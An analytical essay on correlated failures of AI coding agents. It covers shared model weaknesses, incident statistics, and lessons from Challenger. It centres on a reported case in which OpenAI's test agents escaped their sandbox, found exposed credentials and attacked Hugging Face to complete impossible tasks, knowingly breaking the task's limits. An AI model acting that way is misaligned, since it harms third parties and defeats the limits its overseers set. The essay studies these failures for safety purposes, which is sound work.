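Companies that share software can all fail for the same reason on the same day. Every copy of a model has the same weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so an attack that works on one company's agent will often work on another agent that uses the same model. An extension that updates automatically can deliver the same malicious code to thousands of machines within hours. A single credential can give access to many accounts, as the Cursor attacker found.

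Companies can also share safeguards. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox through a previously unknown flaw in a package proxy, later identified as a JFrog product. Such a proxy supplies software packages to machines without direct internet access. Other companies using the same product to confine their agents could have had the same flaw.

Buying from several vendors reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. AIR found the same failure to verify plugins in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. However, agents that share a model won't necessarily all fail at once. Companies give their agents different permissions, and a model's behavior varies from run to run, so even Rehberger's attack on auto mode failed some of the time.

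Suppose an industry has 10,000 companies, each with an independent 1% chance per year of an agent incident that costs it $100,000. The industry can expect 100 incidents a year, costing $10 million in total. The number would vary little from year to year, exceeding 150 in only about one year in a million.

Now suppose the companies share a model and its extensions. Each company has a 0.5% annual chance of an incident from its own causes, and a shared flaw has a 1% annual chance of harming half of the companies at once. The expected number of incidents per company is still 0.005 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.01 a year, or 100 a year across the industry.

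| | Independent causes | Partly shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Expected incidents per year | 100 | 100 |
| Incidents in a typical year | About 100 | About 50 |
| Chance of more than 1,000 incidents in a year | Effectively zero | 1% |
| Cost of a year with the shared failure | Does not apply | About $505 million |

The industry with the shared flaw would usually look safer. It has a 90% chance of going ten years without the shared failure, and if it does, it would have only half as many incidents as the other industry over that time. Anyone who compared the two records would then probably misjudge which industry is safer, and companies could relax their rules during the years without a shared failure.

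The percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real chance of a shared failure. But the example shows that a low count of small incidents is not enough to judge whether a very large one is likely.

### Incident counts and forecasts

The available counts have further problems. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents and hazards includes *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026), a story about AI preventing harm, so counting every entry as a failure would include a success. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Commit Enables North Korean Malware Attack on Crypto Trading Agent* (2026) is more relevant. It describes a change, written with help from Claude Opus, that added a malicious package to a cryptocurrency trading program and allowed theft from the program's users. The monitor's summaries are AI-generated, so a careful count would have to check the original reports.

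Public databases also miss incidents that nobody reports. The company that Salomon and colleagues describe didn't record its agents' deletions of production tables as security incidents, because the deletions were authorised. Segal points out that an employee who runs malware during a secret job interview has a personal reason to keep quiet. But publicity can inflate the count, since a small mishap is more likely to make the news if an AI agent was involved.

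Nakibly and Babo's GitHub search and Anthropic's review of its cybersecurity tests avoid part of this problem. Each covered a defined set of records, so they give real rates, but only for hidden text on GitHub and for one company's tests. They also count each case equally, however much damage it did. Binance, for example, says it stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. If the October theft, in which it lost billions, was the only attack that succeeded, Binance stopped 98% of them.

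Published forecasts are an even more selective sample, because people who expect a disaster have more reason to write about it. The title of O'Reilly's *AI's 'SolarWinds Moment' Will Occur; It's Just a Matter of When* refers to a large supply-chain attack discovered in 2020. The forecast in that title has no deadline, so it can never be proven wrong.

In *The first big AI disaster is yet to happen* (June 2025), Goedecke expected the first big disaster involving a language model to come from an agent. He noted that the first railway disaster with mass casualties came 17 years after the first public passenger locomotive, and the first such airline disaster came 11 years after the first passenger flight. The same intervals, counted from ChatGPT's release in 2022, would put the language model disaster between 2033 and 2039. But two examples are too few to set a date, and Goedecke chose technologies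 that did have disasters. The case he found most plausible was also an agent wrongly denying people healthcare coverage or evicting them, rather than a coding accident.

Willison's forecast is more useful than most because it has a deadline, but he attached no probability to it. His earlier forecasts were wrong, which is evidence against a very high risk. If the chance of a disaster were 50% in every six-month period, six periods in a row without one would happen less than 2% of the time. If the chance were 5%, such a run would happen about 74% of the time, and the chance of at least one disaster over the next five years would still be about 40%.

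## What a major failure would show

If a coding agent caused a major failure, people would disagree about what it proved. Willison's comparison with Challenger is useful because two careful accounts of that accident drew different lessons from the same records.

### Two accounts of Challenger

In 1986, the Presidential Commission traced the Challenger accident to a joint in one of the shuttle's booster rockets, where two rubber rings were supposed to keep hot gas from escaping. A test in 1977 had shown that pressure opened the joint instead of closing it, and that year an engineer at NASA's Marshall centre called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". By the end of 1982, NASA had officially accepted that the second ring was not a reliable backup.

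Hot gas first damaged a ring on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, kept flying, and each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. After worse damage in 1985, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches. A manager at Marshall waived it six times in a row, and the officials in charge of launches never knew.

The night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F. Their managers overruled them at the urging of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, and the objection never reached the senior officials who approved the launch. The Presidential Commission thought those officials would very probably have postponed the launch if they had known all the facts. It also concluded that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risk, apparently because they "got away with it last time".

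The managers misread their data too. They compared the temperatures of only those flights on which heat had affected the rings, and saw no pattern. The full record shows a clear pattern. Heat affected the rings on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven affected would be about 1 in 300. Someone who studied only the sessions in which coding agents caused harm could make the same mistake, so investigators also need records of the sessions that went well.

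Vaughan, who coined "normalization of deviance", expected to find that managers had broken the rules. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls learning from the archives that NASA had consistently followed its own decision procedure. Engineers examined the problem after each flight, fixed it and saw the next shuttle return. Flights with little or no damage followed flights with more, so the fixes seemed to work.

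Both accounts describe a known weakness that an organisation gradually came to accept. The commission put most of the blame on poor decisions and communication. Vaughan emphasised the budgets, deadlines and routines that made those decisions seem reasonable, so on her account new managers could have made the same mistake.

The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 supports Vaughan's argument. NASA had come to treat damage from falling foam as routine maintenance, until a piece fatally damaged the shuttle's wing. The board that investigated the loss also blamed NASA's history and culture, but this isn't independent confirmation, because Vaughan wrote most of the board's chapter on the subject. That is according to *NASA Cultures*, part of a NASA history volume that includes a chapter by her.

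### Where the comparison holds and fails

Many organisations have also come to accept known weaknesses in how they use coding agents, such as agents with excessive access and developers who have turned off approval prompts. When nobody senior knows that these weaknesses have been accepted, the situation resembles the waived launch constraint.

But NASA was one organisation, with design specifications that ruled out damage to the shuttle's O-rings. Many developers never had a rule against giving an agent full access, so they haven't drifted from any standard. NASA could also ground its fleet, while no single body can stop every company's agents.

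The evidence also differs, because NASA's engineers recovered the boosters and could measure the damage after a successful flight, while a company that never examines its agents' successful sessions has no such measurements. Attackers, unlike cold weather, adapt to an organisation's defences.

### Five readings of a future failure

Suppose an agent deletes a payment company's records and all their backups. At least five explanations would compete.

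Critics of language models could argue that no model should hold so much authority. Models can't reliably separate instructions from data, they fail in situations nobody tested, and every copy of a model shares its flaws. Better training might make such failures rarer, but perhaps never rare enough to let a model take irreversible actions. This argument would be most convincing if the failure recurred when investigators replayed the job with other models and clearer instructions.

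Others would blame the company's leaders for ignoring a known risk. The best evidence would be that someone with the power to act received a written warning and decided to carry on. Senator Josh Hawley took this view of the Hugging Face attack and called OpenAI's leadership decisions "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

A security engineer might see this as an ordinary access control failure. Nobody should have issued a token that could delete both the records and the backups, and a faulty script with that token could have done the same damage. Least privilege would have prevented it, whatever the model was like.

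Vague instructions could also have caused the failure. An agent told to "remove the old records" has to guess which ones, and a capable contractor new to the company might guess wrong too. If the agent deleted the right records whenever investigators named them, vague instructions would be the best explanation.

The most worrying possibility is that the agent knew what its users wanted but went against it to complete the task. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argues that an AI "only doing what it was told" can still be misaligned, because misalignment was always expected to look like that. Clearer instructions wouldn't stop such an agent, and it might look for a way around any technical limit.

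### Questions that separate the readings

Investigators could use five questions to tell these explanations apart. The last column applies them to the attack on Hugging Face.

| Question | What the answer would suggest | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Would a person with the same token have done it? | If so, the access or the instructions matter more than the use of AI | Probably not, since few employees would attack another company to pass a test |
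| Did the instructions name the target? | If not, a better task specification might have prevented the harm | Yes, and they named the one permitted method |
| Did the agent disregard a rule? | If it did so knowingly, it acted against its users' wishes | Yes, and many agents recognised that the attack was out of scope |
| Would a limited credential have stopped it? | If so, access control was inadequate | Uncertain, but a properly isolated test environment would have |
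| Did someone with the power to act know of the danger? | If so, the organisation accepted or ignored the risk | In part |

Amazon said that an employee with Kiro's permissions could have made the same mistake, but that doesn't show how often an employee would. To find out, a company would have to give people and agents the same access and instructions and compare their error rates.

Soon after OpenAI's disclosure, MTS Live's *OpenAI's Lab Leak* pointed out that it was hard to judge the models' behaviour without knowing whether their instructions set explicit limits. Wijk and colleagues later found that the instructions did. But the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be broken into by the permitted method, so agents given those programs had no honest way to succeed. The task was therefore badly specified, even though its limits were clear.

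Access control also failed. The agents found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, which they should not have been able to reach. Narrower credentials might have delayed them, but hundreds of agents were looking for other ways in.

OpenAI's knowledge is harder to characterise. On July 5, the company investigated an outage that agents had caused in its package system. It fixed the flaw they had exploited, wiped their messages and allowed testing to resume on July 7. This looks more like Vaughan's account of NASA than a decision to ignore a warning, because staff fixed the problem they found and carried on without understanding how serious it was. "Reckless" would fit better if documents showed that leaders had understood the danger.

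The evidence that no model can safely hold such authority is weaker. Some agents refused to join the attack, and OpenAI's models tried to compromise infrastructure far less often when run with ChatGPT's usual harness. Nobody outside OpenAI has established how training contributed to the misbehaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future inquiries to examine whether particular training runs reinforced it and whether the developer's fixes would address the cause.

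Several explanations of the attack are therefore correct. It probably required impossible tasks, agents that would break a rule, and a route to the internet. If removing any one of these would have prevented the harm, each was a cause, and dividing the blame into percentages makes little sense. A company can choose the most reliable remedy even if it addresses a less alarming cause. Properly isolating the test environment would have protected Hugging Face without changing the agents' tendency to break rules.

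### How people interpreted the July attack

Experts disagreed over whether the agents had gone "rogue". In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward said they had not, because OpenAI had set a task and the system had cheated to complete it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, called the behaviour "definitely rogue" in the sense that it went far beyond what OpenAI intended. They disagreed partly about the word, but Hobbhahn also rejected the idea that the system had simply followed orders. The agents' reasoning, published later, supports him on that point.

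80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* cites the attack as evidence that "we are losing control of AI agents". The organisation has considered this the world's most pressing problem since 2016, so the attack confirmed a view it already held. WeLiveSecurity, a security news site, instead blames a "human failing to control the AI agents". These views are compatible, as Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* (2026) argues that laboratories are responsible for their models' behaviour and also don't fully control it.

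In *The first known runaway AI agent*, Alderson found it implausible that the attack was a publicity stunt, despite having the impression that most commenters believed it was. Hugging Face had reported the breach five days before OpenAI's announcement, without naming OpenAI, and the story was terrible publicity. Lawfare argues, more defensibly, that the breach was real but OpenAI presented it in the way that best suited the company.

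These are the opinions of experts and commentators, so they can't show what the public believed. But many people had settled on an interpretation weeks before the independent investigators published any of the agents' reasoning, and early interpretations can last. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, says the 1986 commission's interpretation dominated later discussion, and that journalists and academics mostly added analysis that confirmed it. Vaughan's book didn't appear until 1996.

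The quality of the first inquiry therefore matters greatly. The Challenger commission questioned managers and engineers in hearings and published their internal memos. OpenAI, by contrast, set the scope of Wijk and colleagues' work and could redact non-public information. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wants the law to require AI companies to admit neutral investigators after serious incidents, with the same kind of access as the US National Transportation Safety Board.

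### Whether a visible failure brings better rules

Some people hope that a limited but visible failure will lead to better rules before something worse happens. A lot changed after July, but the attack did not cause all of it.

| Change | Link to the July attack |
|---|---|
| OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold | Direct |
| Anthropic reviewed its own tests and disclosed three incidents | Direct |
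| Hawley opened an inquiry, and a Senate subcommittee held a hearing | Direct |
| An advocacy group sued to bar OpenAI's agents from accessing other people's systems without permission | Direct |
| Nvidia launched an alliance to share open security tools | Partial: the attack gave it a reason, but Platformer considers it mostly a lobbying effort |
| House members proposed a "kill switch" for dangerous models | Unclear: they unveiled the bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure |
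| House members proposed audits and published safety cases | Unclear: the sponsors had already been revising earlier versions |
| The EU began requiring reports of severe security incidents | None: a 2024 law had set the date |

Astral Codex Ten warned at the time that it might be too soon to attribute the two House bills to the attack. The companies' own changes are much more clearly connected to it. At the Senate hearing, Hawley argued for making developers liable, saying "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). But the SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable, was still a discussion draft in December.

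A failure can also lead to rules that would not have prevented it. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. That power would not have helped in July, because OpenAI didn't discover the attack until after Hugging Face had ended it. Rules that apply only when a company releases a model would not have covered the unreleased model that did most of the damage. Most of the American proposals concern AI laboratories, so they would do little about a developer who leaves a production token where an agent can find it.

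NASA took drastic action after the Challenger disaster, grounding the shuttle for more than two years. But Vaughan argues in her chapter that the reforms left the deeper causes in place, including tight budgets and schedule pressure, and that these causes contributed to the loss of Columbia 17 years later. The most visible cause of a disaster is usually the easiest to fix, and fixing it can make people think they have solved the whole problem.

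The seriousness of a failure does not determine how much attention it gets. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* points out that little about the July hack was new and asks why it had an effect that earlier incidents did not. A visible failure makes new rules more likely, but people who want limits on what coding agents can access have no good reason to expect that the new rules will impose those limits.

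### If no major failure happens

Willison's forecast expires in January 2027. A year without a major failure would be fairly good evidence against a confident prediction of disaster, but weak evidence against a moderate one. Suppose someone thinks the true chance of a major failure in that year was equally likely to be 60% or 5%. If none occurs, the probability that 60% was right falls from 50% to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.95), or about 30%. If the two possibilities were instead 20% and 5%, the probability that 20% was right would fall only to about 46%.

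Judging the year as soon as it ends would also be a mistake, because some incidents come to light late. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI's agents made about 17,000 edits to a German programming wiki in May and June, but researchers didn't publish the evidence until September. A victim would soon notice a loss of $100 million, but might need months to establish whether a coding agent caused it.

Even a year that really was free of major failures wouldn't show which safeguards had worked. Near misses would be more informative. Before the Challenger disaster, damaged O-rings from shuttle flights that returned safely could have warned of the danger. A company could count the forbidden actions its agents attempt and the share that its software blocks. If attempts fall while the agents do similar work, better models or instructions are probably responsible. If attempts stay the same but the software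 blocks a larger share, the enforced limits are working. If neither number improves, the company may have avoided a major failure by luck.
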